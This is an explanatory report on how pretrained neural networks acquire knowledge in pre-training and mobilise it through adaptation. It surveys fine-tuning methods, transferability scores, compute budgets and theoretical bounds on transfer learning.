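# Knowledge acquisition and knowledge mobilisation in pretrained neural networks

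## Two phases of training and what each is said to do

Large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, usually go through two phases of training. During pre-training, developers train the network on broad data before they have chosen a particular task for it. Adaptation is everything they do afterwards to make the network perform a task, whether they train it further or only change its input. On a common account, pre-training is responsible for knowledge acquisition, in which the network comes to encode facts, features or skills, and adaptation is responsible for knowledge mobilisation, in which the encoded knowledge starts to show up in performance on a task.

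Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, illustrate the difference between reproducing a sentence and answering a question with what the sentence contains. In their example, a language model (a network that predicts text) has been pre-trained on a corpus that includes a biography of Abraham Lincoln. It correctly continues "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville, K.Y.", but fails to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" Any large current model will get both right, since text about Lincoln is so common. But a correct answer from such a model proves little, because the same question may have been in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran their controlled version on invented people.

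### What pre-training optimises

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the small example of the line y = mx + b, which is fully determined by two parameters, the slope m and the intercept b. Large networks have billions of parameters, which start out as random numbers. Training runs examples through the network, measures the loss, which is the distance between the output and the target, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Whatever the biography contributed about Lincoln's birthplace is spread across a great many weights rather than held in a single one.

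For most language models the target is the next word (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one). If θ stands for all the weights, the loss on a text x₁, …, x_T is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where p_θ is the probability that the network gives to the word that actually comes next. Suppose it gives "Hodgenville" a probability of 0.01 after "Abraham Lincoln was born in". That word then adds about 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

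The formula also shows how the Lincoln failure can arise. Training has made "Hodgenville" likely after one particular sequence of words. The question is a different sequence, and no term of the sum covers it unless the data contain something similar. Learning often carries over from one wording to another, but the objective does not require it.

Other objectives follow the same pattern with different targets:

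- In masked prediction, the training program blanks out words in the middle of a text and the network has to fill them in from both sides. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, learned this way.
- In supervised pre-training, people have labelled the data beforehand. Vision networks often learn to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. Developers then usually throw away the final sorting layer and keep the rest.
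- In image-text matching, the network receives pictures and captions and learns to give a picture and its own caption similar internal codes.

Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call next-word and masked prediction self-supervised because the targets come from the text itself rather than from human labels. They stress that pre-training does not assume any specific later task. The pre-training task and its score are "upstream", and the later task and its score are "downstream". The network at the end of pre-training is the base model.

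### Ways of adapting a base model

Wankmüller (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis*, writes a prediction ŷ from a document d as two nested steps:

ŷ = f_o( f_l(d, θ_l), θ_o )

The inner function f_l turns the document into a representation, a list of numbers that describes it, and the outer function f_o turns the representation into an answer. In older methods the researcher designed the representation by hand, for instance by counting words. Pre-training instead learns θ_l, the weights of f_l, before adaptation begins. The forms of adaptation differ mainly in which weights they change.

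- Prompting moves no weights. The user might put a few question-and-answer pairs about other people in front of the question, or reword it as "The city where Abraham Lincoln was born is".
- A linear probe freezes the network and trains only a simple linear classifier on its outputs. One could train the classifier to name birthplaces from the numbers the network computes for other people's names, then try it on Lincoln's. Success means that the birthplace is easy to read off the representation.
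- Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the weights on task data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data are example inputs paired with desired outputs, here questions about birthplaces with their answers. The loss is again next-word prediction, applied to the desired output.
- LoRA is fine-tuning on a budget. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the network computes with W + BA. In a network of the size Allen-Zhu and Li mostly use, a square matrix of width 768 has 589,824 entries. A LoRA update of rank 8 has 12,288, about 2% as many.
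- Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with model answers. The network generates its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards the successful ones, and training makes those more probable. If no attempt ever contains "Hodgenville", there is nothing to reward.

Developers usually call the SFT and RL stages "post-training". Adaptation is the wider term, because it takes in prompting and probing too.

### Acquisition and mobilisation under other names

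Few papers use the word "mobilisation", but the idea is common and goes by several names with slightly different meanings.

Allen-Zhu and Li write of knowledge storage and extraction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, prefer encoding and recall, and they define their terms by behaviour, so that the definitions apply to commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. For each question q about a fact f they sample eight responses and compute a grade g(q), the share of gradable responses that are correct. Then

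- the model encodes f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E_f, a set of two tasks that recreate the passage where the fact appeared;
- the model knows f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f, a set of four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed, each in its own phrasing.

An encoded fact is one the model can reproduce in a context like the one in which it was learned, and recall means producing an encoded fact in response to a different form of request. Calderon and colleagues deliberately require success on at least one test for encoding and on every test for recall, because one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while usable knowledge ought to survive rewording. The choice is reasonable, but part of any measured gap comes from the definitions, since passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four.

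Another pair of terms comes from psychology, where Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) distinguished between what is available in memory and what is accessible at a given moment. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Xia and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism" and asked for the word. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When offered four options, it picked "unilateralism" whatever their order. When told that the word begins with u, it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples, compared with none of 20 without the letter and none with a wrong letter. Xia and colleagues call the episode unusually clean, but concede that they cannot tell from their controls whether the model retrieved a stored word or searched among words that fit both the letter and the definition.

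Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) use the wording closest to this report's in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*. They distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but cannot apply, even after fine-tuning on a task built entirely from facts it can already complete.

Research on transfer learning, the reuse of training from one task on another, describes the two phases more in terms of tasks than facts. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) assigns generic transferability to pre-training, which should help with as many downstream tasks as possible, and specific transferability to adaptation, which uses the pretrained model for one kind of task. A network can have high generic transferability without having stored any identifiable fact, so results about features in vision networks do not automatically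 support results about birthplaces in language models, or vice versa.

Pre-training and adaptation are phases of training, but they are often confused with acquisition and mobilisation, which are things that happen to knowledge. Acquisition need not happen only in pre-training, nor mobilisation depend only on adaptation, though the common account pairs them this way. Supervised fine-tuning on questions about a product launched last week can put new facts into the weights, which is acquisition during adaptation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the variety of wording in the pre-training text can determine how easily the model can later recall a fact.

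### Three meanings of "separate problems"

Someone who calls acquisition and mobilisation separate problems may be claiming any of three things. They differ a good deal in strength.

The mildest claim is that acquisition and mobilisation fail in different ways. A model that never encoded Lincoln's birthplace and a model that encoded it but cannot produce it on request both score zero on the question. Calderon and colleagues argue that missing facts call for larger models or wider data, while recall failures call for post-training that improves the use of what the model already encodes. One can test this by sorting errors into the two kinds and checking whether each responds to its own remedy. Errors could sort cleanly and still not respond as predicted. Allen-Zhu and Li describe memorised facts that no later fine-tuning made extractable, a problem they fixed by rewriting the pre-training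 text.

The two phases are said to need different amounts of data, computation and weight change, and usual practice supports this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whereas post-training is moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. Cooper and colleagues put a typical fine-tuning set at hundreds to thousands of examples. Wankmüller cites a 2016 rule of thumb that a deep network needs around 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable results, and notes that starting from a pre-trained model reduces this number.

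These figures are becoming outdated. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, report that post-training now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as the pre-training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The gap has narrowed, but this is still only a few per cent of the 18 trillion tokens used to pre-train the Qwen-2.5 base models. The difference in scale is also little evidence that the two phases differ in kind, since post-training might simply be a smaller amount of the same training.

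The strongest claim is that the two phases are independent, meaning each can be optimised without regard to the other. Let E(p, a) be the error on a downstream task after pre-training recipe p and adaptation method a. Under independence, the best p is the same for every a, and the best a is the same for every p. If this held, one team could optimise the base model for its upstream score, and another team could adapt it without knowing how it was trained. Neither of the milder claims implies independence, because two phases can fail in different ways and require different amounts of resources while the best choice for one still depends on the other.

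Several papers argue that the two phases are not independent. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, warn that a model which memorises domain texts first and learns to apply them later may memorise inefficiently, because nothing in the memorising stage reflects how the knowledge will be used. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) links results in the second phase to whether training steps shrink over the course of the first. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work on safety training in which behaviours acquired during pre-training proved harder to remove than those acquired later, which suggests that when data is introduced matters as well as how much of it there is.

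### The view that the boundary is a convention

A more radical objection is that training is a single process, which people have chosen to divide into phases. Cooper and colleagues call the distinction between pre-training and fine-tuning "not well-defined". They add that when a model goes through three stages, labelling the first two pre-training and the last fine-tuning "is simply a choice".

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases {Dᵢ, Jᵢ}, each with its own data Dᵢ and objective Jᵢ, and each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. Nothing in the sequence marks where acquisition stops. Many developers now add mid-training, which continues pre-training on narrower, higher-quality data before adaptation begins. *A Tutorial on the Pretrain-Finetune Paradigm for Natural Language Processing* (2024) similarly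 notes that fine-tuning uses the same procedure as training a supervised model from scratch, apart from a few new parameters and a small learning rate (the size of each step).

The objection is right that the exact boundary between the two phases can be arbitrary, but the phases can still differ, and the objection does less damage to the distinction between having knowledge and using it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes fine-tuning as essentially more training, but adds that the different inputs make the two processes turn out very differently. Prompting is a harder case for the objection because it involves no training. When a single letter in the prompt takes a model from 0 correct samples in 20 to 20 in 20, the model's weights do not change, so whatever the letter mobilised, or helped the model to work out, did not come from further training.

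Hassid and colleagues put the objection to an experiment. If post-training merely unlocked what pre-training had stored, they reason, a network with random weights should get nowhere when trained on SFT data alone. They took about 3.2 million maths questions with answers and a similar collection for programming, and trained networks of several sizes both from scratch and from Qwen-2.5 base models. The networks trained from scratch did surprisingly well. One with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on a set of competitive programming problems, and one with 7 billion scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. They trailed their pre-trained counterparts by 8 to 20%. The smallest size, 1.5 billion parameters, gives the clearest comparison, on 500 maths problems with one attempt at each:

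| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2.4% |
| SFT only, from random weights | 74.4% |
| Pre-training, then SFT | 90.1% |

SFT on this scale can therefore teach skills, and any account on which it only unlocks them is wrong. But building a skill in an untrained network does not show that SFT also builds it afresh in a base model that already has some of it. The last row of the table is consistent with SFT either building the skill afresh or drawing on what the base model already has. The tests also stay close to the training material, since both consist of maths questions. Facts such as Lincoln's birthplace are a different case, because a network cannot learn them from solved equations, however many it sees.

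## How the split organises research on transfer learning

Whether or not the boundary between pre-training and adaptation is a convention, it has had practical effects. Most papers on transfer learning try to improve one phase while keeping the other fixed, and this habit has shaped what researchers measure and what laboratories fund.

### From frozen features to fine-tuning

At first, researchers who reused a network mostly kept its weights fixed. They ran new images through a network pretrained on ImageNet and fed the resulting numbers, or features, to a simple classifier. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Donahue and colleagues that such features beat many hand-designed image descriptors. In the same year, Yosinski and colleagues reported that fine-tuning the whole transferred network gave better results on new tasks.

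Language research made the same move in 2018. Until then, researchers mostly used pretrained word vectors such as Word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text and the same in every sentence. They usually fed these lists unchanged into a separate model for their task. ELMo ran a language model over the sentence to compute numbers for each word in its context, but its users generally still kept it frozen. With OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, developers instead continued training the whole network and added little more than an output layer. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020) explains the change by noting that fine-tuning is more convenient for many tasks, because frozen features need a more complex task-specific model on top.

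Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, explicitly described the two-stage scheme and said that few papers had studied its second stage, adaptation. Jiang and colleagues (2022) called the scheme the "two-stage lifecycle" of most deep learning applications. Mosbach (2023), in *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, credited recent progress in language processing to this "simple but general pipeline".

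### Holding one phase fixed

The errors E(p, a) form a grid, with a row for each pre-training recipe p and a column for each adaptation method a. Filling the whole grid takes a lot of compute, so a researcher with a new pre-training recipe usually reports one column, adapting every base model in the same way.

A transfer score depends on the method used to mobilise the model's knowledge. A linear probe takes little compute, because the frozen network has to process each example only once, but it measures only what a linear classifier can extract from the network's representations. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt measures what the model can do with a hint about the task. Full fine-tuning is closer to how people use many models, but the score also depends on how carefully the researcher searched for a good learning rate.

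Language model developers often test the base model directly. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* the fixed suite of base-model tests they used to build an open family of models at the Allen Institute for AI. To choose between data mixes with less compute, they train models of at most 1 billion parameters, but models that small do no better than chance on many maths and coding tests. They therefore measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can rise before the model starts getting questions right.

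A new adaptation method calls for a row instead, with several methods applied to the same base model. Peters and colleagues filled in a small grid with two base models, two ways of adapting them and seven tasks. In the frozen condition they fed a learned mixture of the network's layers into a separate model suited to the task. In the fine-tuned condition they trained the whole network with a small output layer, plus, for ELMo on pairs of sentences, a component that compares the two. On three of the tasks the accuracies, in per cent, were:

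| Base model | Weights | Sentiment of film reviews | Entailment between sentences (SICK-E) | Paraphrase detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | frozen | 91.8 | 86.3 | 76.0 |
| ELMo | fine-tuned | 91.2 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
| BERT | frozen | 93.0 | 84.8 | 78.1 |
| BERT | fine-tuned | 93.5 | 85.8 | 84.8 |

On the entailment task, ELMo scores 1.5 points higher than BERT when both models are frozen, but BERT scores 2.5 points higher when both are fine-tuned. On paraphrases, BERT leads by 2.1 points when both are frozen and by 10.1 when both are fine-tuned. For tasks that involve pairs of sentences, Peters and colleagues advise freezing ELMo but fine-tuning BERT, which could not be right if the two phases were independent.

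The grid is small, and a lead of 1.5 points on one dataset could partly be noise. Peters and colleagues suspect that BERT does well on sentence pairs because its pre-training included judging whether one sentence follows another. But they name architecture as a possible confound, since ELMo processes words one after another while BERT relates every word to every other. The confound seems serious, because fine-tuned ELMo fell from 80.2 to 38.5 on a test of sentence similarity without the component that compares the sentences.

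Small details of a protocol can also change the result. On the task of finding names of people and places, frozen ELMo scored 91.9 with one thin layer on top and 95.5 with a small recurrent network added. Fine-tuned ELMo scored between 95.1 and 95.5. A benchmark that allowed only the thin layer would have shown that freezing lowers the score by more than three points, while one that also allowed the recurrent network would have shown no difference. In larger comparisons of vision models, rankings can also change with the protocol. To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues judge candidate mixes of mid-training data on both the quality of the base model and its "post-trainability", meaning how well it responds to post-training.

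### Training a small part of the network

As base models grew, fine-tuning every weight became awkward, because each task then needs its own full copy of the network. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 would update about 175 billion weights. LoRA trains 37.7 million, roughly one for every 4,600. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Delta Tuning*, gave the search for such methods its name, the delta being the small set of numbers that changes, and sorted the methods into three families:

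- Addition-based methods insert new trainable parts into a frozen network. An adapter is a small module that squeezes its input into fewer numbers and expands it again. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that the network processes alongside the real text.
- Specification-based methods choose some of the existing weights and freeze the others. BitFit, for instance, trains only the bias terms, the counterparts of b in y = mx + b.
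- Reparameterisation-based methods, such as LoRA, train a compact description of the change to a large weight matrix.

Ding and colleagues used more than 100 language tasks to compare full fine-tuning with methods that train far fewer parameters. Full fine-tuning performed best and converged fastest, and none of the other methods clearly beat the rest. Combining several of them usually worked better than using one, but the best combination varied with the base model, the task and the amount of data. A ranking from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights) may therefore not hold on another, although this research depends on such comparisons.

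The methods may also differ less than their designs suggest. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Different Tunes Played with Equal Skill*, mapped adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA into a shared low-dimensional space. A solution they found there with one method often still worked when they translated it into another.

### Predicting which checkpoint will transfer

Fine-tuning every candidate pretrained network to find the best one takes a lot of compute. Since about 2019 researchers have tried to predict how well each candidate would do after fine-tuning, using a score that takes little compute. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) computes its score from a single pass of the new data through a pretrained classifier, with no further training.

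Suppose the classifier sorts images into cats and trucks, and the new task is to tell foxes from buses.

1. Run the new images through the classifier and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. Say each of two foxes gets 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck", and each of two buses gets the reverse.
2. Work out how the new labels go with the old ones. "Cat" received a total probability of 2.0 across the four images, 1.6 of it from foxes, so P(fox | cat) = 0.8. In the same way P(bus | truck) = 0.8.
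3. Predict each new label by way of the old ones. A fox gets the label "fox" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a bus gets "bus" with the same probability.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With θ(xᵢ)_z for the probability that the classifier θ gives to old label z on image xᵢ, and yᵢ for the image's correct new label,

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ(xᵢ)_z

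In the example this is log 0.68, or about −0.39. A classifier that gave the same output for every image would score log 0.5, about −0.69, and the best possible score is 0.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, LEEP never exceeds the average log-likelihood of the best new classification layer trained on the same frozen features. The bound can be loose. In the example, a new layer could separate foxes from buses perfectly, because the network gives them quite different outputs. The proof does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the features, so the evidence there is empirical. Nguyen and colleagues built 200 target tasks per source model from a standard image collection and found that LEEP tracked the accuracy of the adapted networks.

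LEEP also requires a network with a classification layer, which many self-supervised models lack. LogME, a later score, works without one by estimating how probable the new labels are given the network's features, under a Bayesian linear model. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, a 2026 study, distinguishes scores like these, which are based on static features, from others intended to model what happens during fine-tuning.

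In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), Singh, Hess and Vanschoren tested such scores on a widely used benchmark of eleven vision networks. They measured agreement with the true ranking using a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top places. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. LogME did best of the scores, averaging 0.57 over six datasets. A fixed list that ordered the networks mainly by size and ignored the dataset averaged 0.91. When they removed the larger versions, leaving one network per family, every score's correlation fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. They designed the fixed list to exploit the regularities of this benchmark, so it is not a general method for choosing models. But its result shows that much of the scores' apparent success came from favouring larger networks, which do better.

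Results on other data are mixed. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.83 for LogME on two sets of surgical videos, while another score, TransRate, ranked the stronger models lower. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), no score for ranking pretrained convolutional networks had a positive correlation on every target dataset. *ModelLens* (2026) points out that with tens of thousands of public models, even one pass per candidate takes too much compute. Someone with a handful of candidates of similar size would probably do better to fine-tune them all and compare the results.

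### Separate budgets and separate releases

Large developers use the split to organise their reports on models. Ettinger and colleagues describe each stage of training Olmo 3. The base model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training, 100 billion in mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion that include long documents. Post-training then consists of SFT, preference tuning (which trains the model to favour the better of two responses) and RL. They publish the data and checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can start from any of them. For the 32-billion-parameter version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

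Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computation used to develop the whole Olmo 3 family, including the experiments and failed runs before the final runs. The percentages below are calculated from their totals, which exclude the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

| Stage | GPU-hours, final runs | Share | GPU-hours including development | Share |
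|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 86% | 4,074,452 | 49% |
| Mid-training, long documents and data mixing | 62,183 | 4% | 2,481,054 | 30% |
| SFT | 21,293 | 1% | 299,635 | 4% |
| Preference tuning | 1,947 | 0.1% | 67,269 | 1% |
| RL | 115,142 | 8% | 1,412,630 | 17% |

Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the cost of the final training runs, but about half of the total once experiments are included. The stages after pre-training are short, but developers run them many times with different data and settings. Ettinger and colleagues say this is necessary because the theory of post-training, and of RL in particular, is less developed. Reports that give only final figures therefore probably understate the effort spent on adaptation. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, attributes about 235,000 of its roughly 250,000 GPU-hours to pre-training and 4,000 to post-training.

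The proportions of compute can reverse for a team that starts from someone else's base model. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), RL took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pre-training, SFT and preference tuning together took 327.

Releasing the stages separately also lets outside researchers study how they interact. One variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, skips SFT and applies RL directly to the base model. Most earlier studies of this kind used base models whose training data were secret, so an apparent gain from RL could have come from test questions the model had already seen. Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can check whether they include the test questions.

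### Work that crosses the line

Jiang and colleagues noted in 2022 that the gap between the stages was narrowing, and that methods on both sides were responsible. On the pre-training side they point to meta-learning. Ordinary pre-training minimises the loss of the base model as it stands. Meta-learning minimises the loss that the model will have after a little adaptation. In the best-known version, which Finn and colleagues published in 2017, the adaptation can be a single training step of size α on each task i. The two objectives are then

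ordinary: minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

meta-learning: minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

where ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the slope of the loss on task i.

A toy case with one weight shows how much the solutions to the two objectives can differ. Let task A have the loss (θ − 1)² and task B the loss θ²/4, and let α be 0.5. The ordinary objective is smallest at θ = 0.8, where the two losses add up to 0.2. The meta-learning objective is smallest at θ = 0, where they add up to 1. But from 0, one step on task A moves the weight to 1, where its loss is zero, and task B's loss is already zero. From 0.8, one step on task B only lowers the weight to 0.6, which leaves a loss of 0.09.

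Choosing by upstream score would rule out the better starting point here. Meta-learning builds the dependence between the two phases into its objective, since the best starting parameters θ depend on the kind of adaptation expected. This makes the method somewhat less general, because the developer needs practice tasks that resemble the later ones and has to guess in advance how people will adapt the model.

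Prompting recasts the downstream task as the pre-training task. To classify a film review, one can add "Overall, the film was" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "great" and "terrible" as the next word. The task needs no new output layer, because the network is still predicting the next word, as it did in pre-training. GPT-3 made this approach famous. Prompting also complicates comparisons of base models, since a poorly worded prompt can make a good model perform badly.

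Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use one training rule from start to finish. Pre-training, mid-training and SFT already share the next-word loss, and Song and colleagues show that a suitable form of RL amounts to next-word training on the model's own successful attempts. The model tries each question several times. If a fraction p̂ of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt enters the loss with weight 1/p̂ and the wrong ones get weight 0. With 4 correct attempts out of 16, each correct attempt gets a weight of 4.

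The model's own answers then become one more source of text, and the developer can mix sources in any proportion at any time. Conventional, or staged, training is the special case that puts all the weight on one source and then switches abruptly to the next. Song and colleagues tested the idea by training a network with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles. For the same total computation, mixed training reached higher accuracy than staged training on held-out puzzles and a higher pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

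A puzzle-solving network of that size is very different from a commercial model. The gain comes from overlapping the stages of training, while their order stays the same. General text still comes first, worked puzzles enter only in the last part of pre-training, and RL follows with the puzzles still included.

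## Theory: separate costs and usable information

An experiment like Song and colleagues' can show that a recipe works without explaining why pre-training and adaptation need such different amounts of data. Theorists have studied that question, and the related one of how a network can hold knowledge it cannot use, with models simple enough to allow proofs.

### Paying for features and paying for a task

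Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, reduce a network to two steps. The input is a list of d numbers. A matrix B, which all tasks share, turns it into k features, with k much smaller than d. Each task t then takes its own weighted sum of the features, with weights w_t. The true answers follow the same pattern, plus random noise of variance σ². Training has two stages:

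1. Pre-training takes T source tasks with n₁ examples each, and finds the B and the weights w₁, …, w_T that together give the smallest squared error.
2. Adaptation freezes B and uses n₂ examples of a new task to fit that task's k weights. This is a linear probe.

Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error on the new task (beyond what the noise makes unavoidable) is at most a constant times

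σ² × [ kd·log(κn₁) / (c·n₁T) + (k + log(1/δ)) / n₂ ]

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, κ reflects how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions, and c measures how well the source tasks' inputs cover those of the new task. Without the constants and logarithms, and in units of σ², the bound is

kd / (n₁T) + k / n₂

Each term is a number of unknowns divided by a number of examples. The matrix B has kd entries, and all n₁T pre-training examples help to estimate them. The new task has k weights of its own and n₂ examples to fit them. Learning the task from scratch would mean fitting d weights to those n₂ examples, with an error of about d/n₂.

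Suppose inputs have 1,000 dimensions, the tasks share 10 features, and pre-training covers 100 tasks with 10,000 examples each. The new task has 100 examples. The table gives the bound for this case and some variations.

| Data | Pre-training term | Task term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Ten times the pre-training examples | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| Ten times the task examples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
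| No pre-training, 100 task examples | none | 10 | 10 |

The last row represents failure, since 100 examples cannot determine 1,000 weights. Learning from scratch would take about 9,000 examples to match the total of 0.11 with pre-training. The simplified formula makes pre-training look somewhat better than it is, because it omits a logarithm. The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so the full formula would raise the pre-training term from 0.01 to about 0.09, but the total would still be about fifty times smaller than without pre-training.

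The bound adds a pre-training term and an adaptation term, and extra data for one phase does not reduce the other phase's term. Once the pre-training term is small, more pre-training examples barely help, because the bound cannot fall below k/n₂. This gives a clear reason why adaptation can work with so few examples, and it is the best theoretical support for the claim that the two phases need different amounts of data.

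But the conditions are demanding. A shared set of features must exist, pre-training must find the best fit to its data, and there must be at least 2k source tasks. Each source task also needs many more examples than the input has dimensions, which is enough to learn that task without help from the others. Du and colleagues prove similar two-part bounds for nonlinear features and for a two-layer network whose shared layer need not be narrow. In the two-layer case, a limit on the size of the weights takes the place of a small k, and the error falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

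### Where the two phases stay connected

An earlier guarantee for pre-training, by Maurer and colleagues in 2016, improved with the number of source tasks but not with the number of examples in each. They assumed that the source tasks and the new task were random draws from the same pool, and they gave a case in which no better guarantee is possible under that assumption. Du and colleagues avoid this limit by requiring the source tasks to be diverse instead of randomly drawn. This means that the tasks' weights w₁, …, w_T, stacked into a matrix, must use all k feature directions to a roughly similar degree.

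Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend this idea to other kinds of features, task and loss. With C_H for the complexity of the possible representations and C_F for that of the task-specific part, their bound is roughly

(1/ν) × √( (C_H + T·C_F) / (n₁T) ) + √( C_F / n₂ )

The number ν measures how diverse the source tasks are, and it divides only the pre-training term. A candidate representation's shortfall on a task is how much worse it does than the true representation when the task gets the best possible layer on top. The source tasks are diverse with parameter ν if, for every candidate, the worst-case shortfall among the new tasks is at most the average shortfall on the source tasks divided by ν, plus a small allowance. If ν is 0.01, an upstream error could become a downstream error a hundred times as large.

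For yes-or-no tasks with linear features, Tripuraneni and colleagues show that ν depends on the feature direction that the source tasks use least. Suppose there are just two features and each of 100 source tasks depends on one of them:

- If 50 tasks use each feature, the relevant quantity is 0.5.
- If 99 tasks use the first and one uses the second, it is 0.01, and the pre-training term becomes 50 times larger.
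- If all 100 use the first, it is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

In the last case, no amount of pre-training data helps with a new task that needs the second feature, because nothing in the data distinguishes representations with that feature from those without it. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) extends the condition to a different class of problems and adds a similar one for inputs, because training does not constrain the learned features in regions without examples. In the bound by Du and colleagues, the constant c represents this condition on inputs.

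So the costs separate, but the choice of pre-training data still depends on the later tasks. A base model that has learned the first feature perfectly has a perfect upstream score even when ν is zero for the tasks it is later used for. The theory therefore does not support treating pre-training and adaptation as independent. It also covers only one column of the grid E(p, a), because adaptation in it always means fitting a small model on frozen features. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning of the representation to future work.

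The diversity can also come from a single dataset. Du and colleagues note that their results apply to a single classification problem with many categories, where the categories serve as the tasks. This may be one reason ImageNet, which has many kinds of object, has been so useful for pre-training, though real photographs and deep networks do not exactly satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### Information that a limited reader can use

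The bounds above assume that a weighted sum of the features gives the answer, but a representation can contain the answer in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The standard measure of information, Shannon's mutual information I(X; Y), does not capture this difference, because it is the reduction in uncertainty about Y for an observer who knows X and can do unlimited computation. For example, if everyone's full name is unique, a person's name determines where they were born, so names have the maximum possible mutual information with birthplaces. Any representation that keeps different names distinct has the same mutual information, including the one inside an untrained network, so training on biographies cannot increase it.

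Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a set 𝒱 of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Each rule f looks at x and gives probabilities to the possible answers. It also has a default guess, f[∅], for when it sees nothing. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any rule in 𝒱 can reach:

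H_𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_𝒱(Y | ∅) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log f[∅](y)

This is the same loss that language models minimise on the next word. The usable information is the difference that seeing X makes:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues also require that a reader can always ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped error, usable information equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y.

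A representation can contain information that a given classifier can't use. Suppose a network represents whether someone was born in the United States by two numbers, each +1 or −1. The numbers have the same sign if the answer is yes and opposite signs if it is no, and all four combinations are equally common. The pair determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the two numbers. Any weights that push (+1, +1) towards "yes" push (−1, −1) towards "no", although the right answer is "yes" for both. The best it can do is set both weights to zero and guess, so the usable information for a linear classifier is 0 bits.

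If another layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the linear reader recovers the full bit. The multiplication adds no new information about the person, yet usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Shannon information cannot rise this way, because no calculation on X can increase I(X; Y), a result known as the data processing inequality.

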